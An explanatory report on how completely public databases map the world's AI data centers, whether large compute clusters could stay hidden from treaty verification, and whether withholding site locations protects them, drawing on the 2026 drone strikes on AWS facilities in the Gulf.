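An analyst can study the link between two data centers only after somebody has found both. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on November 6, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The database had started a year earlier with 13 sites, all in the United States, and about 15% coverage. By mid-September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44% coverage, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

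The increase from 44% to 45% is much smaller than the uncertainty, so it doesn't show that coverage improved that autumn. Coverage can also stay flat while the database grows, because companies keep buying chips. In late November, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with 15.7 GW of combined IT power. Colossus 2 had reached 1.475 million H100-equivalents, up from about 1.1 million in an earlier version of the list and slightly above the 1.4 million forecast in 2025.

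### Using chip sales to estimate the total

Nobody has a full list of AI data centers, so nobody can count the missing ones directly. Epoch AI instead compares the sites it has found with the chips that manufacturers have sold:

coverage = computing capacity at mapped sites / computing capacity of all AI chips sold

The total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated sales by the largest chip designers. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips it sold, so Epoch AI estimates that number by dividing the revenue from each type of chip by an estimated price.

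Estimates of chip sales based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, which is $25,000 per chip. But Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. For the next generation, Blackwell, Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million chips through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million Huang stated.

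Nvidia's chips are the best documented. Epoch AI estimates sales of Google's chips starting from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and sales of Huawei's chips by combining figures from outside analysts. It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two.

The capacity at mapped sites is uncertain too, because most of it is estimated from cooling equipment and a guess about the type of chip. Errors at individual sites partly cancel in the total, but an error that affects many sites, such as a wrong assumption about which chips Microsoft was installing in a given quarter, does not. Because both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain, an interval from 30% to 78% is unsurprising.

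The 45% may somewhat understate the share of working chips at mapped sites, because the sales total includes chips that customers have received but not yet installed and chips that have gone out of service. But the total also leaves out smaller chip designers, which makes coverage look better than it is.

Corrections can also change the totals by as much as a very large data center would. An April 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that Epoch's separate database of chip owners had been counting some of Oracle's chips twice. The double counting had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total.

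### Unmapped is not the same as hidden

The other 55% is largely data centers that Epoch AI hasn't tried to map or hasn't reached yet. With some exceptions, Epoch AI covers only sites that opened in 2024 or later, so an older Google data center full of AI chips could be missing even though Google lists it on its website.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's ownership data to attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or about 78%, to particular companies. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because the 5% correction in April implies a total of about 20 million in that unit. If 78% of the world's capacity has a known owner and 45% is on the map, at least 33% has a known owner but no mapped location. The two percentages come from different dates, so the comparison is rough.

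The ownership data attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming a company. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Some could be in hidden facilities, but these figures aren't evidence that any exist.

### Which sites are missing?

Small sites are the most obvious gap. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes only sites that will have at least roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. A site just under the US threshold could hold about 69,000 H100s, assuming 1.275 kW per chip plus 14% for other computing equipment. Twenty 50 MW sites would together have as much IT power as one of the world's largest campuses, but none would meet the US threshold.

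Rented space is harder to find than a small building because the tenant may not have built anything. A company that rents one hall in a colocation facility shares the landlord's generators and cooling, and the permits are in the landlord's name. The company could rent halls in ten cities without appearing in any record that an analyst would normally search. Even whole buildings can be hard to identify. The standard AWS design, for example, has no obvious cooling outside.

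The map is also much better for the United States than for most other countries. Epoch AI covers 15 sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Where governments publish few permits, satellite images can still show a finished building, but it is harder to learn how many more the owner plans. Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold abroad partly to balance its coverage, but this doesn't make up for the missing documents.

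Sales records can even put chips in the wrong country, because they show the first buyer's address and smugglers may have moved the chips since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000 of those 660,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

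### What outsiders know about Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how much an outsider can learn about a Chinese site. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 170 MW, its computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and its capital cost at $6.4 billion. Its construction history comes mostly from satellite images.

| Date | Main evidence | Estimated IT power in operation |
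|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Official ceremony; land clearing | 0 MW |
| June 2025 | One finished building with some fans turning | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Another finished building, with fans turning and cars outside | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | A third finished building with fans turning | 170 MW |
| December 2026 | Local government notice about a fourth building | 216 MW (forecast) |
| February 2028 | A fifth building under construction | 351 MW (forecast) |

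Water vapor also helped show whether a building was running. In a March 2026 image, Epoch AI saw what looked like vapor above some of the first building's cooling towers, which suggested that the building was still running. The next building had cooling towers but no visible vapor, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI waited until May to count it.

Part of the campus also looks like an ordinary data center. Crews cleared three zones at the same time, but only two later received enough cooling to suggest AI chips. Counting every large building on the site would have overestimated its AI capacity.

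Epoch AI also used a Chinese local government announcement that one building had completed its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. It took this to mean that the structure was finished, since there had been little construction activity in August, and assumed that installing servers would take three more months. The December date is therefore a forecast.

The chip figures depend on weaker evidence. One report says that the building due in 2028 can hold 100,000 Huawei Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI assumes from the timing that these will be the 950DT version. It then multiplies 100,000 by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district, to get 76,000 chips. It applies the same percentage to the other buildings, but the district average may not fit a new building owned by Huawei.

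Identifying the chips matters more than usual in China, because sites with the same power can have very different computing capacities. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Abilene has about 1,240, based on Epoch AI's figures. If Horinger used the same mix of chips as Abilene, its 170 MW would provide about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Huawei owns the site, so it's reasonable to assume it uses its own chips there, but a satellite image of the cooling towers couldn't confirm this.

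In early November, Epoch AI calculated that Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The later figure for Colossus 2 lowers that share to about 5.5%.

Ownership can be less certain at other Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger data center elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW of IT power and about 123,000 H100-equivalents. It says ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. VNET, which runs the campus, has said that it handles work related to training.

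A leak may be the only source on a tenant's plans. TechNode (2026) reported that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia and use them to answer users' requests. It reportedly has no current plan to train models on them. No image could distinguish these uses. But the report relies on unnamed sources and describes a plan, so it is weak evidence of the site's eventual use.

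### What announcements leave out

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, searched for data center projects in 193 countries. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States, representing $360 billion of investment. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each country, checked the results by hand and recorded 26 details per project. When the tool found nothing clear, they searched the web and industry databases themselves.

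Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for 53% of the projects. These accounted for only 36% of the investment, so the expensive projects were better documented. Among projects reported to involve AI, 48% had no identified operator, and these made up 25% of the investment. Most sources didn't give the number of chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. This can mislead because construction and hardware costs differ between countries.

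China shows the limits of this method most clearly. In Richardson and colleagues' dataset, Chinese companies operated 0% of the AI projects by value, even though the dataset includes projects in China. Richardson and colleagues say their figures for Chinese operators are probably too low, and that some governments deliberately underreport computing projects. They also finished collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the spending at Horinger. Even so, China has several large AI companies, so the 0% figure is mainly a result of gaps in what gets published.

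The wording of the search may also have favored projects that governments wanted to publicize. Although the standard question gave data centers and partnerships with large companies as examples, it asked about "sovereign compute projects," a phrase governments use for computers meant to serve national goals. A private company expanding an existing building would be easier to miss.

A list built from announcements includes projects that may never be finished and misses sites whose owners had no reason to announce them. Satellite images mainly help check the announced projects, since an analyst still needs a lead to find an unannounced site.

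### Could a frontier-scale cluster stay unmapped?

The five largest data centers on Epoch AI's list have between 769,000 and 1.475 million H100-equivalents each. A smaller cluster of 500,000, with the same mix of chips as Abilene, would need about 400 MW of IT power. It would cost about $15 billion at Epoch AI's standard estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with an analysis of how to enforce it, argues that satellites and aircraft can spot large data centers by their buildings, heat and electricity supply. Even free satellite images show the power lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much electricity as large data centers. According to the proposal, probably no large data center currently gets its power through buried transmission lines.

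Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can reliably reveal an AI data center of about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide it. The cooling equipment at that size is unusually large for the building, whereas at about 1 MW it looks much like the equipment at a hospital or hotel.

The main evidence given for the 10 MW figure is a single test of image-recognition software. The software identified every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed four with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Recognizing a data center in a sample is easier than searching a whole country for one, where false alarms become a problem. This helps explain why Epoch AI can miss sites far above 10 MW even though software can recognize them.

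The number of candidate sites also rises quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that, with 70% confidence, puts the number of data centers worldwide above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325. For those above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. The range for data centers above 10 MW is probably too low because it misses some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves. Hanso (2025) reports in *More Than Meets the AI* that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023, although that category may not match the 10 MW cutoff.

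None of these counts is limited to AI, but they give an idea of how much work it would take to check known sites. If a fresh, sharp image costs $3,000, photographing 1,325 sites once would cost about $4 million, which a government could easily afford. Photographing 30,000 would cost $90 million, and many of the images would show buildings with nothing distinctive outside.

Electricity records have a similar problem. A constant load of 10 MW stands out to a utility, but factories, hospitals and bitcoin mines can have one too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. The records also usually belong to the utility, so outsiders may need its cooperation to see them.

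Researchers who design treaties trust these methods less than researchers who build databases do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers." Few companies make the chips, and many small sites could act as one large one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and open sources as "less robust" supplements to six other kinds of checks, including devices that monitor chips, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

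Much of this difference comes from the standard of proof. A database that misses half the world's chips can still be useful, but a treaty partner wants to know that nothing important is missing, even if a government is trying to deceive it.

Informants could help with sites that images miss, since building and running a large cluster takes many people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use. But the programs' success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so informants become less useful at about the same site size as satellites do.

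Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule it out. Their rough upper limit on hidden computing power is the number of chips that nobody can trace, which they expect to be around a million after further research. That limit is too high to be reassuring, since it would allow a hidden cluster as large as Abilene. It is also about the same size as the accounting error that Epoch AI corrected in April.

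Heat would seldom reveal a running underwater data center, but satellites and ship tracking could reveal its construction and maintenance, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026).

A frontier-scale cluster built openly in the United States will probably appear on public maps before long. Abroad, a large site can be missing for months because nobody has added it. Horinger's first building was running by June 2025, but Epoch AI's database covered only American sites when it launched that November. Construction at Horinger had begun with an official ceremony two years earlier, so the site was missing because the database's coverage was incomplete, not because anyone had hidden it. It is less certain that open sources would reveal a site that a government was determined to hide.

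### Would the fiber give away a dispersed cluster?

Heim and Pilz argue that a company couldn't keep a project secret by spreading its chips over many smaller, linked sites, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Each site would still be large. Even if the sites were small enough to escape notice, the company would need huge amounts of fiber to connect them, and governments could easily track the construction.

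A company may not need to dig to connect its data centers, because it could lease unused fiber strands or, like Microsoft, repurpose older fiber. A lease leaves a contract, which may be private, but no long trench.

The amount of fiber determines which argument is stronger. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW network needs about 120 pairs of strands because it trains a model with 72 trillion parameters. For a model with 2 trillion, the largest whose training Epoch AI knew in detail, the gradients would be 36 times smaller:

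2 × 10¹² parameters × 16 bits = 32 terabits

Four pairs, each carrying 51.2 Tbps, could move that in about 0.16 seconds, which would fit within the same quarter-second limit even with the time light takes to travel 4,800 km. A carrier could plausibly have four spare pairs (eight strands) in an existing cable. A continuous route with 120 spare pairs would be much harder to find, so the largest model would probably require new cable on at least part of the route.

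This calculation favors the reply for models of roughly today's known sizes, but neither it nor fiber maps show that any particular route has spare strands. An analyst therefore can't rule out a link between two sites just because there was no digging, or assume one just because an old cable runs nearby.

Spending on fiber offers some support for the other side. Transformer reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Deals that large are hard to keep quiet, and some of the money may well pay for new construction. But the total is far more than Epoch AI's network would cost, so most of it presumably serves other purposes. The deals show that building a very large network attracts attention, but not that leasing a few strands would.

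Observers also have to distinguish digging for AI data center links from ordinary telecom work. Carriers lay cable for many customers at once, and a trench permit names the carrier more often than the customer. A new route that ends at a remote AI campus would be a much stronger clue than a new cable between two large cities.

Changes in training could weaken the construction argument further. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips than the first stage of training, which reduces the need for fiber and large sites. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned that reinforcement learning was still less well understood.

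Heim and Pilz also argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train frontier models, even when they combine several sites. A government could ask those companies and their suppliers where the chips went. Cloud companies also keep records of their customers' use, so they would know who had rented a lot of computing capacity. Outsiders generally can't see those records. They can usually learn that a company bought many chips before they can find all the buildings that hold them.

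## Does withholding location data protect the sites?

Some people who map data centers withhold the exact locations. The security argument for this is that individually harmless records can be combined into a map that helps an attacker. A doctoral student's map of fiber set off a well-known dispute over this argument in 2003.

### A map made from harmless records

*Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (Blumenfeld, 2003), a Washington Post article, describes how Sean Gorman, a George Mason University student, mapped American businesses by sector and the fiber network that connects them. All of his material was publicly available on the internet, but combining it let him pick a bank in Manhattan and see whose lines ran into it. He and his research partner, Laurie Schintler, showed the map to technology chiefs from large financial companies. One click on a cable brought up the names of 25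 telecommunications providers.

The executives suggested the pair shouldn't be allowed to leave with the laptop. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called the project "a cookbook" for exploiting the country's weaknesses and recommended against distributing it openly. Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as White House cyberterrorism chief, said Gorman should get his grade, and then he and his professor should burn the work.

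The university kept the research in a locked lab and decided that Gorman could publish only its most general parts. It also insisted that the Post not print his results. The government ordered none of this. Kathleen Sullivan, then dean of Stanford Law School, told Blumenfeld that such an order would be unconstitutional, and that the government used research funding to encourage silence instead.

Gorman eventually published his method but not his data. He had promised to do this in July 2003, according to CNN's *Infrastruction Weak Spots* (2003). He earned his doctorate in 2004, after assuring Homeland Security that he could put the more sensitive material in a separate report. In 2006, he and two of his professors founded a mapping company, and Homeland Security became one of its main clients, according to Rappaport's *On the Map*.

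The split seems to have hindered the research fairly little. Schintler said in ScienceBlog's *George Mason University at Forefront of Homeland Security Efforts* that the map was mainly a way to test mathematical models, and that they could have used the interstate highways instead. But other researchers couldn't check the map.

It is much harder to tell whether secrecy prevented an attack. The source material stayed public, so anyone with enough patience could have repeated the work. The clearest benefit came from showing the map to executives who could act on it. They hadn't realized how much their systems depended on one another, and afterwards their industry group planned an exercise simulating a cyberattack and a bombing. That is a reason to share a map with the infrastructure's owners, but not necessarily to publish it.

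Michael Vatis, the first director of a federal center for protecting infrastructure, told Blumenfeld that publishing a weakness is dangerous until someone fixes it, but he didn't think "security through obscurity" would win in the long run. His warning about publishing applies best to weaknesses that someone can fix, such as a shared conduit, since a company can buy a second route. It applies less well to a data center's location, because nobody can move the building.

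### Amazon's list of its own buildings

After Gorman's map, which came from public records, the next big disclosure was a leak. In October 2018, WikiLeaks' *Amazon Atlas* (2018) published an internal Amazon document from late 2015 that lists the addresses and some operating details of more than 100 data centers in 15 cities and nine countries. According to Axios' *WikiLeaks outs Amazon's alleged data center locations* (2018), 38 of them were in Virginia.

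Amazon had tried to keep these sites obscure by using company names such as VaData and Vandalay Industries, according to TechSpot's *Wikileaks dumps Amazon data center locations for all to see*. People had still found a few of the buildings after a natural disaster caused an outage or someone connected a government record to Amazon. The trade publication Data Center Knowledge wrote that the WikiLeaks document, if real, would be the most detailed information about Amazon's data centers ever published. Amazon and its main competitors normally disclosed only the region.

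The addresses of Amazon's own large buildings were probably the least damaging part of the list. According to WikiLeaks, Amazon more often rented space in other companies' data centers, with little indication that it was there. Satellite images could not have shown these rentals, but the trade publication DCD reported that the list names some of the landlords, including Equinix and CyrusOne. TechSpot found that the list also included contact names, phone numbers and email addresses for many of the sites, along with notes on requirements at particular facilities.

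AWS declined to comment to DCD. The document was almost three years old when it came out, so some of its phone numbers had presumably changed, but large data centers usually stay in the same place much longer than that.

### What researchers publish, and why

Publishing locations can help people who live near the sites. In Southaven, Mississippi, neighbors of xAI's power plant heard the turbines before the public had any record of them. Aerial photographs then gave them evidence they could take to regulators and a court. Planners need locations too, because a developer may ask several utilities to supply the same project, and the requests look like separate data centers until someone matches them. Publishing a site's location also lets others correct mistakes about it, such as Epoch AI's first estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater.

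The creators of four datasets have drawn the line in different places.

| Dataset | Location data available to others | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data center database | Individual sites, with satellite images | Helping the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the construction boom |
| Water study by Guidi and Dominici | Totals by state, river basin and grid region, but no addresses or coordinates | The facility data contains commercially sensitive information |
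| InterTubes, by Durairajan and colleagues | The long-haul fiber map and its datasets | Encouraging others to help improve the map |
| iGDB, by Anderson et al. | Connected cities, but not the carriers' exact paths | Many carriers regard the paths as a security risk |

Only iGDB cites security as a reason for withholding information. Epoch AI's launch announcement doesn't discuss the risk of attack, but it points out that cooling equipment is hard to hide, which implies that publishing a site's location reveals little that a determined observer couldn't find.

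*The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) estimates the water use of 472 facilities. Guidi and Dominici released their code but not the facilities' names, addresses or coordinates. The terms of a data license may be part of the reason, because their inventory comes from an earlier study by Guidi and colleagues that began with Baxtel's commercial records. Anyone can run the code on made-up inputs, but checking a particular facility's location requires authorized data.

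The missing coordinates matter little for the study's main purpose. The study estimates total water use at about 300 billion liters a year, three-quarters of it consumed in generating electricity. Three of the 24 grid regions that host the facilities account for 59% of that electricity-related water, and a grid planner can use this result without knowing the facilities' addresses. The study is much less useful to a resident who wants to know about one building, and even the coordinates wouldn't help much, because the study assumes the same cooling-water intensity at every site.

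InterTubes is the closest comparison to Gorman's map. In 2015, Durairajan and colleagues made it available through a data portal run by the Department of Homeland Security, where an official had advised against open distribution of Gorman's work 12 years earlier. They also wrote that anyone with similar records could repeat the method for another part of the world. This was not necessarily a complete reversal by the department, because InterTubes shows which carriers share a conduit between cities but not which bank or data center is at the end of each cable, the connection that alarmed the executives in 2003.

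### Legal ways to keep information back

Public-records laws let agencies withhold some of what companies give them. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. In 2019, the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use by ruling that a company doesn't have to show release would cause substantial competitive harm. But the act covers only federal agencies, and most data center permits come from states, counties and cities, which follow state records laws.

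Air permits give mapmakers a lot of information, partly because the Clean Air Act doesn't let companies keep emission data confidential. Federal rules define this data to include a general description of the source's location, to the extent needed to identify the source. A company may be able to keep its chips out of the public file, but it would have trouble keeping out 50 diesel generators.

Electricity has a stricter rule. Blumenfeld's article illustrates why the industry wanted one with the story of John Derrick, the chairman of the utility company Pepco Holdings. An atlas company had offered him a color-coded map of the country's power plants and transmission lines, and he wanted to know why such information was public. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can now withhold critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), which covers engineering details and descriptions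 of vulnerabilities that could help someone plan an attack. A 2015 law exempts CEII from state disclosure laws as well as federal ones. People with a legitimate need can still apply to see it if they sign a confidentiality agreement.

The commission's definition excludes information that gives only a facility's general location. A utility can therefore protect the design of a substation next to a data center, but not the fact that it is there. This distinction is sensible because anyone driving past can see the substation but not its control system. The rule applies to the energy system, so it doesn't protect the layout of the computer halls.

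A company can also voluntarily give the federal government information under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which exempts that information from disclosure. The exemption doesn't cover the same facts when someone obtains them independently, for example from a satellite image.

Confidentiality agreements with local governments take effect much earlier. A developer may ask county officials to sign one before it reveals its name or negotiates a tax break. The project then appears in public under a code name, as Google's Agate project in Nebraska did. Officials who have signed can't tell residents who is behind the plan. But the agreements usually can't override the state's public-records law, and the developer will eventually need permits.

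These agreements therefore hide a site mostly before there is anything on it to attack. An agreement that expires when construction begins offers almost no protection against drones or bombs. It may help a company buy land cheaply or keep its plans from a competitor. Much of the harm falls on residents, who lose time to object before officials make commitments.

The European Union has tried to combine disclosure with confidentiality. A 2023 directive required member states to make owners publish basic facts about data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power, including the owner, the operator and the municipality. It allows exceptions for business secrets and exempts sites used only for defense or civil protection. The EU publishes data from its central database only in aggregate, so researchers can't download a list of sites from it.

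### Limits on satellite images

Governments can also restrict satellite images, but mostly those from companies they license. A 1996 US law bars American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign competitors. The limit was 2 m per pixel until 2020, when regulators changed it to 40 cm. At 40 cm, an analyst can identify generators and cooling towers, so the law no longer does much to hide a data center.

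The US government can also order the satellite companies it licenses to temporarily stop collecting or selling certain images. Such an order doesn't bind Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites or Chinese companies. It could still make sense in a war, when a recent image might show an attacker whether a strike worked. The order could help hide a data center's current condition, even though its address was probably known before the war.

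Online maps are an even weaker barrier. The company that runs the map usually doesn't control every image of a place, so someone who finds a blurred or outdated picture can look for another.

### The attacks of 2026

On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that banking, payment and ride-hailing services in the Gulf were disrupted for more than 24 hours.

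Withholding information did not protect Amazon's data centers from Iranian strikes. The company doesn't normally disclose even how many data centers it has, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). In the same article, Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology at the University of Notre Dame, said that buildings this large are hard to hide.

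Neither AP nor Tom's Hardware explains how Iran found the sites. It could have used satellites, local informants, business records or a public map. The 2018 leak is an unlikely source, because the nine countries on Amazon's list didn't include the Emirates or Bahrain.

Iran may not have aimed at the site in Bahrain. AWS said a drone that landed nearby caused the damage, and Murphy (2026), in *Ce que les frappes iraniennes sur des centres de données Amazon changent*, is less certain that this strike was deliberate. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the site because AWS hosts US military work there, but it had an obvious reason to present a near miss as a success.

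Ten days later, Iran threatened a much longer list of targets. Tasnim, a news agency tied to the Guard, named about 30 sites belonging to seven American companies, according to TradingPedia's *Iran-Linked Media Flags Big Tech Sites as Regional Targets* (2026). The list included the two Emirati data centers that drones had already hit. It also included ordinary offices, such as Palantir's in Tel Aviv, so much of it could have come from public directories. The list appeared after the strikes, so it isn't evidence of how Iran planned them.

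The most direct use of a public map was in an April video that threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI was to be the first tenant. The video zooms in on what looks like empty desert in Google Maps, according to Republic World's *Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google*. It then switches to a simulated night-vision view that appears to reveal the whole campus. The on-screen message accuses Google of hiding the site, but the site would also look empty if Google's image was taken before construction.

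The video shows that Iran's military used a public map for propaganda, but it doesn't show that the military used the map to choose a target. The campus was already public knowledge. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that President Trump watched Emirati leaders unveil the plans during a visit in May 2025.

In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) reported that satellite images supported the claim of a strike. Recent images like these can let the public check a government's account, but they may also show the attacker what is still standing.

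In the United States, prosecutors say a man put a bomb on a breaker at a substation in Mesa, Arizona, causing nearly $148,000 in damage, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026). The substation serves a nearby data center. The charges of arson, burglary, weapons offenses and criminal damage do not establish that the data center was the target or that he found the substation on a map.

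The events of 2026 provide no good evidence that public maps of data centers led to an attack. They don't rule it out either, since attackers have little reason to explain how they found a building. The evidence against relying on secrecy is stronger, because drones hit Amazon's sites even though the company had kept quiet about them.

### What a published location adds

The value of a published location depends on what an attacker could find without it.

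| Adversary | What it can do without a published map | What the map adds |
|---|---|---|
| State with its own imaging satellites | Photograph large sites and watch them grow | Some saved time and a check on its own analysis |
| State or armed group without them | Buy images, read announcements and recruit informants | A ready-made list to choose from |
| Local attacker | See the building from the road or read about it in the news | Perhaps a reason to consider it important |
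| Spy seeking an AI model | Look for employees to recruit or networks to break into | A building to focus on, if the map also names the tenant |

A map is most useful to an attacker who is choosing among many sites. An attacker with a particular campus in mind needs only its address, which local news may already have printed. Finding the largest site, or several that belong to one company, would take the kind of work Business Insider did when it requested permits in all 50 states. A compiled database saves attackers that work, which is the best remaining argument for withholding one. The argument is weak when the attacker is a government that can afford satellites and missiles, and such governments have done the most damage so far.

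The argument is stronger for small sites, especially rented halls in colocation facilities, where the address helps only an attacker who also knows the tenant. It is weakest for the AI campuses. Hindustan Times noted that these tend to be far larger than the cloud data centers that Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. Emirati officials have discussed putting data centers underground and placing drone defenses nearby. Both would be expensive, but unlike secrecy, they could still work after an attacker had found the site.

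### Facts still worth protecting

The tenant's identity can matter more than the address, because it can be the motive for an attack. The Guard explained the Bahrain attack by citing whose work the computers were doing, and its Stargate video was about a campus known for OpenAI. Yet OpenAI hadn't signed a lease there more than six months after the March strikes, according to Hindustan Times. A rumor or an old announcement can evidently attract a threat just as a real tenant can, and a company that says nothing leaves the rumor uncorrected.

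Keeping tenants secret also makes regulation harder, because a regulator who wants to know which companies can train frontier models has to know who uses the chips. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the main tenant but not individual customers or the particular work in each hall. The case for secrecy is strongest for military work. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that certain classified US government work stays in facilities on American soil, so the Guard may have been wrong about what was in Bahrain.

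Operators also have good reason to keep confidential which buildings back each other up. AWS designs each region to survive the loss of one zone, a group of data centers with its own power and network connections. In March, the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, and the region couldn't absorb the loss. Customers need to know that backups exist and are far enough apart, but they don't need a public diagram of which building takes over from which.

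Whether to withhold fiber strand assignments is easier to decide. Satellite images and conduit maps don't show them, and neighbors and grid planners have no use for them. Customers who buy two links as backups for each other do need them, because both links could share a trench, but a carrier can tell those customers privately. The Open Fibre Data Standard already comes close to this division between public and private data, since its published example leaves out who leases the strands.

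Internal layout has the least public value. Residents may want to know how many generators a site has and how loud they are, but not where the network rooms are or how deliveries get through the gate. Some of this information becomes public because permit applications often include blueprints. An agency could remove the floor plans and staff contacts and still publish the address, the owner and the number of generators.
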